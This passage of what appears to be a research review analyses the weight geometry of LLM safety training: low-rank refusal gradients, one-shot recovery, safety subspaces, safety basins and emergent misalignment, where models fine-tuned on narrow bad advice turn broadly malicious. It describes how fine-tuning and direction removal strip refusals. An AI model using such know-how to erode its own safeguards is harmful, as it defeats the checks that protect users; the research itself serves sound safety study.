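(δᵢ·δⱼ)(aᵢ·aⱼ)

If two refusals start with the same word, their δ vectors near the output are likely to be similar. Their inputs are plausibly similar too, because every answer comes right after the same marker that opens the assistant's turn. If both are similar, many refusals would push the weights in nearly the same direction. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding in *Safety at One Shot* that safety gradients have approximately low matrix rank.

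*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) works out part of this link using stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix is spread over. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, 1.25 if 80% do, and 5 if refusals are split evenly among five first tokens.

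In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, more varied openings were associated with gradients and activation changes of higher stable rank. They also made refusals harder to remove by deleting a single direction from the activations. This supports the first half of the link, from repeated words to concentrated gradients. But deleting a direction in activation space is a different test from fine-tuning the weights.

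A shared opening can affect refusals even when its words have nothing to do with safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on explanations of why requests were unsafe, without explicit refusals. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every explanation made the models refuse more harmless requests, apparently because they had learned to associate the phrase with refusing.

Concentrated gradients during safety training also don't guarantee high curvature afterwards. In the two-choice example, the true curvature p(1 − p) is highest when the model is undecided and almost zero once it refuses reliably. A shared opening could therefore create a direction that has high curvature during safety training but is flat by the end. Its curvature would rise again only after fine-tuning made refusals uncertain.

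Researchers could separate the two accounts by varying depth and wording independently. This is possible because recovery examples can make safety deeper without changing the refusal phrases, and the phrases can be varied without making safety deeper. If shared openings cause the concentration, varying them should spread out the leading eigenvalues of the true Fisher matrix, and recovery examples with the usual phrases should have less effect. Computing this matrix separately for early and late tokens would show which positions produce its steep directions. Researchers would then have to fine-tune each version by the same distance in weight space to find out whether the spread protects refusals.

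The answer may also depend on how developers train newer models. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe. Such answers probably share an opening less often than refusals do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision, which changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment rather than mainly in the first few tokens.

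Different training doesn't necessarily remove the fragility, however. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Training on written reasoning changed how the models computed refusals. But no method met all three of these goals: avoiding the concentration of refusals in a few fragile components, preserving general ability, and keeping safety behaviour correctable through small edits.

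## Whether safety has weight directions of its own

If many refusals push the weights in similar directions, safety might occupy a small region of weight space that other abilities don't use. This would require both concentration, meaning that refusals depend on only a few weight directions, and exclusivity, meaning that those directions affect little else.

Safety can be concentrated in a few weight directions that other skills also use. Suppose a model has three weights, x, y and z, and its tendency to refuse is 10x + 0.1y while its skill at mathematics is 10x + 5z. Refusals depend almost entirely on x, but mathematics skill also depends on x. The gradient of the mathematics score is (10, 0, 5), with 80% of its squared length along x, so training on mathematics would change refusals too. Freezing x would protect refusals but remove the fastest way to learn mathematics.

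### Recovery from one refusal

Some of the most striking evidence for concentration comes from *Safety at One Shot*. Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models by training them on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. They used an algorithm to pick this example from 256 refusals, then trained each model on it for ten passes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

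| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original model | After fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
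| Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The repair left Mistral slightly safer than the original model, though its recovery looks weaker than Llama's because Mistral was less safe to begin with. The models also kept what they had learned. Llama's score on dialogue summaries was 71.3 both before and after the repair. Even after Llama was trained on 1,000 harmful examples, training on one refusal reduced its rate of harmful responses from 99.4% to 0%.

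The damaged models must still have been able to recognise harmful requests, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes, because a single exchange can't teach a model which of several hundred other requests are harmful.

The choice of example mattered in one series of tests. Llama-2-7B answered 95.2% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. A general refusal lowered this to between 0% and 0.3%, whereas a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. But the example didn't have to be a clear refusal. In another test, the user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. That exchange also brought both Llama models to 0%.

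Quick recoveries can be misleading, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once in models trained to behave badly, but much of the effect came from a difference in response length. When the lengths were evened out, the models again went through repeated cycles of damage and repair. Zhang and colleagues' refusals are also very short, and a control with equally short but harmless answers would show how much of the recovery depends on the refusals' content.

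### The spectrum of the safety gradient

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the low matrix rank of the safety gradient. The gradient's twenty strongest rank-one components accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size in the four models they tested.

Part of this concentration comes from the number of tokens rather than from safety. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one column-times-row product per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A 40-token exchange about cooking would also have a gradient of rank 40 or less. Zhang and colleagues write that safety gradients are the most concentrated, but their table contains no other kind of gradient for comparison.

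They also compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient from all 256. Let U and Ū contain the left singular vectors of the two gradients, which describe changes on the output side of the matrix. The similarity is

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This score was between 0.83 and 0.94 in most cases, with a low of 0.75 for one example on Llama-2. High scores would mean that different refusals push the weights in similar directions, which would explain why one can stand in for many.

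But φ depends on the number of singular vectors it includes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is 0.005 for two random sets of 20 directions and 0.73 for two random sets of 3,000. If the average gradient had full rank, any gradient would score 1. This result would also need a comparison with benign gradients of the same rank.

A more direct test added the strongest components of the safety gradient to the damaged weights without further training:

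θ_new = θ − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_ku_kv_kᵀ)

The sum covers the components in every matrix, and α sets the strength of the correction. With k = 20, the correction restored the original level of safety. Because the terms stay in fixed proportion to one another, changing α moves the weights along a single line.

Such a line must exist, because the line from the damaged weights back to the original ones restores safety by definition. The useful finding is that one example is enough to find a line that works. This shows that changing the weights in a few directions can bring refusals back, but not that refusals depend only on those directions.

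The same test suggests that these directions are not exclusive to safety, since they restored refusals but also affected whether the model answered ordinary questions. In a Llama-2 model trained on a database task and 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate dropped sharply once α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests, and its performance on the task fell rapidly.

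Pruning experiments provide another kind of evidence that safety is concentrated in few weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study found under 3% of a model's weights contribute to its safety training.

### Projections onto the alignment update

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether any weight directions affect safety alone. They started from the alignment update, the weight difference between a base model and its safety-trained or instruction-trained version. If safety has its own directions, the largest changes in this update are a natural place to look for them, and several proposed defences do so.

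For each weight matrix, they found the k output directions in which alignment had changed the matrix most. These are the leading left singular vectors of the alignment update. With the vectors as the columns of U_k, the matrix P = U_kU_kᵀ projects any other change onto the directions they span. The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model, called the resulting change ΔW, and rebuilt the model in two ways:

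W_aligned + PΔW (keep only the part in the alignment subspace)

W_aligned + (I − P)ΔW (remove that part)

They varied k from 1% to 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment update and the leading singular vectors of a random matrix.

One set of models was trained on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. In both sets, the alignment subspace retained about the same share of the squared length of ΔW as the random subspaces did, so neither kind of training had moved the weights especially far along the alignment directions.

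The kept parts nevertheless had different effects. The table compares the original aligned model with models that keep the full change, only the part in the leading quarter of the alignment directions, or only the part in a quarter of the directions from a random matrix. It gives accuracy on school mathematics for the models trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness score for those trained on harmful answers.

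| Model | Accuracy, %: original / full | Accuracy, %: alignment / random | Harmfulness: original / full | Harmfulness: alignment / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 36 | 21 / 17 | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 61 | 53 / 50 | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 72 | 64 / 63 | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 81 | 74 / 75 | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |
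| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 30 | 24 / 23 | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are influential in general rather than specific to safety, because changes along them affected both mathematics and harmfulness more than changes along random directions did. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the alignment directions raised harmfulness noticeably more than random directions did, but they raised accuracy by at most one percentage point more, which is about the size of the sampling error. For Llama-2-7B, harmfulness rose by 0.60 in the alignment subspace and by 0.17 in the random one. The alignment directions may therefore have some special link to safety, although the accuracy of the larger models also had less room to rise.

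The next experiment used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The harmful answers raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score to 3.08, which was most of the increase caused by purely harmful training. If harmful learning had its own directions, removing them should have lowered this score without reducing accuracy in mathematics. Instead, harmfulness and accuracy fell together as the researchers removed more of the update. Removing the alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster.

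With the mixture, the alignment subspace also lost its special effect on Llama-2-7B. When the researchers kept a quarter of the directions, the model's harmfulness score was 1.91 for the alignment subspace and for both controls.

### Overlaps between updates

Safety directions could also lie outside the largest changes made by alignment. To search more widely, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the mathematics, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. For each update, they took enough leading singular vectors to cover a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the vectors for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

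‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

The sign of an update doesn't affect this measure, so the alignment and harmful updates would overlap completely if harmful training simply reversed alignment. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model.

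The mathematics and harmful runs both began at the aligned model and used the same training settings, which might explain this. But that explanation doesn't fit a second set of models, which the researchers made by training base models only on safe answers. The mathematics and harmful runs again shared a starting point, yet the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, and far more than the harmful update did.

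In the second set, training on safe answers lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, and Llama-3.2-1B's only from 4.13 to 3.41. The weight changes from this training may therefore be weak evidence about the changes that make a model refuse reliably.

Several checks support the main result. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from learning in any layer. The pattern also held for a Llama-3.2-1B model trained for safety on pairs of better and worse answers. In two Qwen models, general-knowledge scores stayed level under all projections and the models rarely refused harmless requests, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness.

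### The reach of these tests

The experiments cover five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The Llama models provide a clearer test than the Qwen models, which never became very harmful. Even the full harmful update left the Qwen models with scores between 2.09 and 2.16, so the projections could produce only small differences. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the alignment and random subspaces was 0.16 on a five-point scale, and the tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

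The method can also miss small structures. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the leading quarter of the output directions contains 1,024 vectors. Each can combine with any of the 4,096 input directions, so the subspace has about 4.2 million dimensions. Even the smallest subspace tested, with 1% of the output directions, has more than 160,000 dimensions in a matrix this size. A few directions used only for safety could lie inside either subspace without changing the averages much.

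Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, which they found by the size of weight changes rather than their effect. A small weight change can affect behavior more than a large one. In the model with refusal score 10x + 0.1y, an update of 0.1 in x and 1 in y has 99% of its squared length along y, but x accounts for 91% of the change in refusals. A method that ranks directions by size would pick y. Springer and colleagues' definition instead ranks directions by curvature, which measures sensitivity, so these results don't test it.

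Ponkshe and colleagues have therefore ruled out the idea that the largest changes made by alignment affect safety and little else, but they have not shown that every weight involved in safety is also used for other abilities.

### A small set of weights for harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues found partly separate weights with a finer method. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers once something has bypassed its refusals. Each weight received the score

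I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −I(w), so a large negative score marks a weight that makes the answer more likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions and set the highest-ranking of the rest to zero.

Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmfulness under several kinds of attack, while most general abilities changed little. Removing weights selected using malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

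The method excludes weights that ordinary tasks need, so the weights it removes are bound to be fairly separate from those tasks. The informative result is that there were enough of these weights that removing them disrupted harmful answers. The researchers could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities when they tried to remove it in the same way.

The separation was incomplete. Removing the weights hurt instruction-following most and made the models refuse more often, including when people asked for harmless financial advice. Training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the models had needed the removed weights to produce those answers but could learn to produce them without those weights.

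Safety training seems to create much of this separation. The researchers tested a series of checkpoints from the open model OLMo-3-7B. They could disrupt harmful answers without relying on refusals only in checkpoints from after the model had trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Other models differed in a similar way before and after safety training, and the separation was stronger in larger models.

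These weights are largely distinct from the ones that make a model refuse. Orgad and colleagues could impair either refusals or the ability to produce harmful answers without impairing the other. The result is therefore evidence that some weights are partly exclusive to producing harmful answers, but it doesn't show the same for refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, offers another way to study shared directions. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security flaws, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It differs from a loss of refusals because the questions are harmless.

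According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and showed that LoRA was sufficient. In one setup, they added only a single rank-one LoRA adapter, so a change of the lowest possible rank can alter answers across many subjects.

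Soligo and colleagues (2025) then compared the changes inside such models. They averaged a model's activations and computed a direction that could increase or reduce bad behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

This is a similarity between activations, and completely different weight changes can have the same effect on activations. For example, the rank-one changes uaᵀ and ubᵀ both push a layer's output along u, but they are perpendicular in weight space if the input directions they respond to, a and b, are perpendicular.

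The similarity also depends on the form of the data. Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In another model, when the medical advice was rewritten as code, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original one. Removing the direction found with insecure code even made the model trained on medical advice behave worse. The high similarities may therefore reflect what advice-giving datasets have in common rather than a single direction for misbehaviour.

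Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, looked for shared directions in the weights. They fine-tuned a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then subtracted one weight change from the other. Adding the result to a model's weights could induce misalignment. Orgad and colleagues report that weight changes from emergent-misalignment training also align with such directions. This bears more directly on whether weight directions are shared than similarity between activations does.

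### Broad and narrow solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice learns to give bad advice on other subjects too, although it could in principle learn to do so only about medicine. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) explain that the optimiser finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. They report that the broad solution is more efficient, because a smaller weight change achieves the same training loss, and more stable, because disturbing the weights does less to undo it.

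A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model represents every question by two numbers, (1, 0.5) for medical questions and (1, 0) for all others. Training must find weights (w₁, w₂) that give medical questions a "bad advice" score of 1:

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

The shortest solution is (0.8, 0.4), with length 0.89. It gives other questions a score of 0.8, so the bad advice spreads to them. A narrow solution must score them 0, which requires the weights (0, 2), with length 2. The narrow solution is more than twice as long because it can use only the small difference between medical questions and the rest.

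Starting from zero, gradient descent on medical questions alone finds the short, broad solution. If noise is proportional to the size of the change, the broad solution is also more stable, because the narrow one receives more than twice as much noise. The training loss has the same curvature at both solutions, so at least in this example, the broad solution's advantage doesn't come from a flatter loss.

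Evidence from other researchers is limited but compatible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the advice as well as the others but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and found none. The runs may all have reached similar solutions, so a better one could still exist.

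The effect also depends on the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues changed the format but not the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. The questions most affected were those whose activations in the original model were closest to those of the training data. This matches what the linear example predicts, since a question there receives more of the bad-advice score the more it resembles a medical one.

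### Removing what the datasets share

If different datasets use the same directions, blocking those directions should prevent broad misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this in Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, and these four sets overlapped far more than random sets would.

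Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow behavior.

Nadaf then prevented the weights from changing along the same activation directions. This left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Later layers might have turned other weight changes into the same behaviour. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, the result shows that a direction with a strong effect in the activations may be the wrong one to block in the weights.

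Blocking a second set of directions, built from the actual weight changes of three misaligned models, worked slightly better. It reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at playing a bad character on request. These directions therefore had some specific link to misalignment, but other abilities depended on them too.

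Orgad and colleagues obtained a cleaner separation by removing individual weights before fine-tuning. Removing weights identified from one kind of bad advice reduced broad misalignment after training on that kind of advice, and often after training on another kind. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have the same effect, which suggests that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests depend on different weights.

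### How far the findings agree

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A gradient from one refusal can point in a direction that restores safety, while the full alignment update also includes improvements in following instructions, keeping to a format and solving problems. Its largest directions would then be useful for many kinds of learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. The same model could also contain tens of thousands of weights used mainly for harmful answers, which an analysis of the whole update would not detect.

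Sharing directions with other tasks is also more harmful when refusals depend on only a few directions. If refusals depend strongly on those few, a small change made for another task can affect them substantially, whereas training would have to disturb many directions to do the same if refusals depended weakly on millions. Whether this happens depends on how strongly refusals respond to each direction and how far training moves along it, and an overlap score measures neither.

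Zhang and colleagues write in *Safety at One Shot* that the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients. Opposite directions span the same line, so safety and harmful updates should overlap heavily, but Ponkshe and colleagues found a higher overlap between other pairs of updates. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues studied gradients at a damaged model, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied total weight changes from long training runs. Measuring both in the same models, with benign gradients as a control, would show whether this is the reason.

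The other disagreement is about whether broad misbehaviour can be separated from the narrow behaviour the model was trained on. Nadaf's strongest intervention removed both, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed much of the broad misbehaviour and kept the narrow behaviour. Individual weights may separate the two better than activation directions do. But Nadaf judged narrow and broad behaviour with the same alignment score, so anything that improved answers in general would have reduced both. Running the two interventions on the same model, with a separate test of the narrow behaviour, would distinguish these explanations.

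## Whether safety directions are steep, and how training drifts into them

When refusals share weight directions with other tasks, they are most at risk if they change sharply along those directions. Researchers have tested how sharply refusals change by shifting a chat model's weights and checking whether it still refuses. The model keeps refusing after sizeable random changes but stops after changes of the same size in certain directions.

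### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They scaled each change to the layer it affected, so a change of strength 0.1 altered every layer by 10% of its length. At each strength, they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

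All four models kept refusing up to a certain strength, then abruptly stopped. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region in which the models keep refusing. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Just outside the basin, the smaller Llama-2 was still fluent. At strength 0.25 in one direction, it solved an arithmetic problem but complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At strength 0.5 it produced gibberish, which also counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The edge of the basin therefore marks a real loss of refusals, but attack success rates far beyond it are high because gibberish is counted as success.

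Behaviour can change abruptly even when the loss changes smoothly. Suppose that a model always picks the most likely first word, and that "Sorry" scores 4 higher than "Sure". If random changes of increasing strength shrink this lead smoothly, the answer stays the same until the lead reaches zero, and then it flips. Requests with similar leads flip at about the same strength of change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which develops the account of basins described earlier, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that likelihood-based scores do change smoothly. They doubt that thresholds explain everything, because models inside the basin often reworded their answers and still got them right.

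The flat interior is equally weak evidence about the steepest directions, since the effect of a random move depends mainly on average curvature. Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee that shows how large the gap between random and worst-case changes could be. For a model with random noise added to its weights, it limits the damage from any further change, whatever its direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, at which the safety score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Across 7 billion weights, such noise has a total length of about 250. But the stronger of their two bounds guarantees a score above 0.5 only for fine-tuning changes shorter than about 0.004. Real fine-tuning may do far less damage than the bound allows, so one has to test particular directions.

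### Directions that leave the basin sooner

Chen and colleagues compared several directions in Qwen2.5-7B, scaling all the changes to the same length. Scores along the direction from the model to an official fine-tuned version behaved much as they did along random directions. The direction produced by one pass through the Alpaca instruction data had a narrower basin with a sharper edge. Moving along the direction produced by only ten steps of training on harmful answers quickly destroyed safety but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Every ability collapsed along the worst direction, which they found by optimisation, at the smallest distance they plotted, so that direction was not specific to safety.

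A model moved along a direction can leave the basin early because of slope rather than curvature. If the safety loss rises with a slope of 1, a move of length 0.5 adds 0.5. If the slope is zero and the curvature is 4, the same move also adds 0.5. Slope is a plausible explanation in the case of harmful fine-tuning, which directly trains the model to stop refusing. The comparison shows that refusals are more sensitive in some directions than in others, but not that the sensitive directions have high curvature.

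The width of the basin also gave little protection in practice. Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety over random changes to its weights and got 85.3 for Llama-2 and 73.3 for Vicuna, where higher is safer. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama-2 complied slightly less often each time, but both models lost nearly all their refusals, and two models are too few to establish whether a higher score means more safety after fine-tuning.

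In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two chosen directions instead of the random ones. Llama-2 stayed safe under large changes along its alignment update, but only under small changes along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this a narrow safety basin and conclude that changes perpendicular to the alignment update quickly compromise safety.

That conclusion is too broad. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment update, and refusals persist best when the weights move in random directions. There must also be a limit to how far the weights can safely move along the alignment update, because moving back far enough gives the base model, which is much less safe. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the particular direction of harmful training is dangerous. This direction had an average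 cosine of only 0.0006 with the alignment update, so harmful training does not simply reverse alignment.

### Why random updates should be safe

The results for random changes raise a question: if safety depends on a few directions among billions, why doesn't ordinary fine-tuning almost always miss them? Springer and colleagues try to answer it.

The theory defines the sensitive subspace as the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F, the Fisher matrix for safe answers. In a model with n weights, a random direction has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in this subspace. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one ten-millionth. As in the earlier estimate for random moves, the expected damage depends on the average eigenvalue, which is tiny if only a few eigenvalues are large.

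Fine-tuning often does far more damage than this estimate allows, so its steps can't be random with respect to the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues distinguish two explanations. The fine-tuning gradient may overlap with the sensitive subspace from the start, which they call the first-order regime. Or training may start by moving perpendicular to the subspace, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss may then bend the path into it. Most of their theory concerns this second case, the second-order regime.

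### The three conditions

Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the original model, and let P project a vector onto the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues call the following conditions together the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
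- **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is a positive constant.

The matrix F^½ has the same eigenvectors as F, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of F's. Half the squared length of F^½Δθ is the estimated safety loss from a weight change Δθ.

The vector Hg appears because it is the acceleration of training. If the steps are small enough to treat time t as continuous, the weights move with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at a rate of H times the velocity, or −Hg, so the velocity −g changes at a rate of +Hg. The position after a short time is therefore

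θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The second term does have one if the coupling condition holds, so the weights move into the subspace by a distance that grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of this distance and therefore grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient overlaps with the subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues suggest this is why refusals seem to fail suddenly.

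### A worked example

Suppose that a model has two weights, u and s, both starting at zero:

safety loss = ½ · 100 · s²

fine-tuning loss = −u + 0.1su

Safety depends only on s, and is steep along it. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training increases u and leaves s alone. But the slope along s is 0.1u, which is no longer zero once u has grown. It pushes s below zero. The acceleration Hg is (0, −0.1), which gives

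s ≈ −0.05t²

The safety loss is then about 0.125t⁴, or 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2.

Adding a term 0.1s to the fine-tuning loss makes s also drift downwards at a rate of 0.1 from the start. Only about 1% of the gradient's squared length lies along s, but this drift alone raises the safety loss by 0.5 at t = 1, four times as much as the curvature alone. The table gives the approximate safety loss.

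| Cause of movement along s | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature only | 0.125 | 2 | 32 |
| Initial drift only | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Both, in the same direction | 1.125 | 8 | 72 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.125 | 0 | 8 |

Even a slight initial overlap can therefore matter more than curvature early in training. Curvature can also undo damage. In the last row, the initial drift points the other way, and the bending path brings s back to zero at t = 2.

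The choice of optimiser can increase the initial overlap. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example with drift, the gradient is (−1, 0.1), and Adam would move u and s equally far, so half of the step's squared length would lie along s, instead of 1% under gradient descent. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, so a gradient that satisfies the orthogonality condition does not guarantee a safe first step under Adam.

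### Limits of the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as structurally inevitable, but their conclusion follows only if the coupling condition holds. In the first example, s would never move without the term 0.1su. The researchers did not measure γ for any model, and several of the fine-tuning runs described earlier left refusals unchanged or made them more frequent.

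The main text also states the law as λγ²t⁴, which has an extra factor of λ. The definition of γ already includes the steepness of the safety loss through F^½, and the proof in the paper's appendix ends at γ²t⁴. In the example, F^½ is 10 along s and Hg is −0.1, so γ is 1 and the safety loss of 0.125t⁴ equals γ²t⁴/8. Multiplying this by λ, which is 100, would overestimate the damage a hundredfold.

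A more serious problem is that the safe region may bend along with the path. Keep the first fine-tuning loss, but change the safety loss to

50(s + 0.05u²)²

At the origin, this has the same Fisher matrix as before, so all three conditions hold with the same γ. But the safety loss is now lowest along the curve s = −0.05u². Training follows almost the same curve, because u ≈ t and s ≈ −0.05t², so the safety loss stays close to zero.

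The proof does not cover this case because it treats the safety loss as a fixed parabola and puts everything else in an error term of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. The appendix considers a sensitive subspace that rotates during training, but the law then holds only if γ exceeds ρ, a constant that reflects the speed of rotation. In the curved valley, γ and ρ are both 1, so this condition is not met. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss therefore causes harm only if the path bends away from the region where the model remains safe.

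Springer and colleagues also assume that the original model is already optimal at safety, so the safety loss has no slope there. If a real model is not optimal, any slope along the training path changes the safety loss in proportion to t. Initial overlap adds a term in t², and curvature coupling adds one in t⁴. Coupling is therefore the slowest of these effects to appear, and the fourth-power law can describe the start of training only if the other two are very small.

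The safety loss also counts every departure from the original behaviour as damage. In the example, s = 0.2 and s = −0.2 give the same loss, even if one of them makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether answers become more or less harmful.

### Concentration and steepness in real models

Springer and colleagues used a random projection to compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, then estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. Their evidence for the low-rank condition is the sharp fall in the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues.

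Some of this drop would appear in any model. A matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, so at least 3,996 of its 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero. Only the drop within the first 100 eigenvalues is informative, and interpreting it requires a comparison with some other skill.

The theorem linking low-rank activations to a low-rank Fisher matrix also gives only a weak bound. If the relevant activations span r dimensions and the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, the Fisher matrix has rank at most 4,096r. For r = 10, that allows 40,960 directions, which is a small share of the weight matrix's 16.8 million parameters but far more than a few.

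*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares safety with one other skill, using 100 refusals and 100 science questions. In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Safety was therefore more concentrated than science, but refusals often begin alike, which could explain part of the difference.

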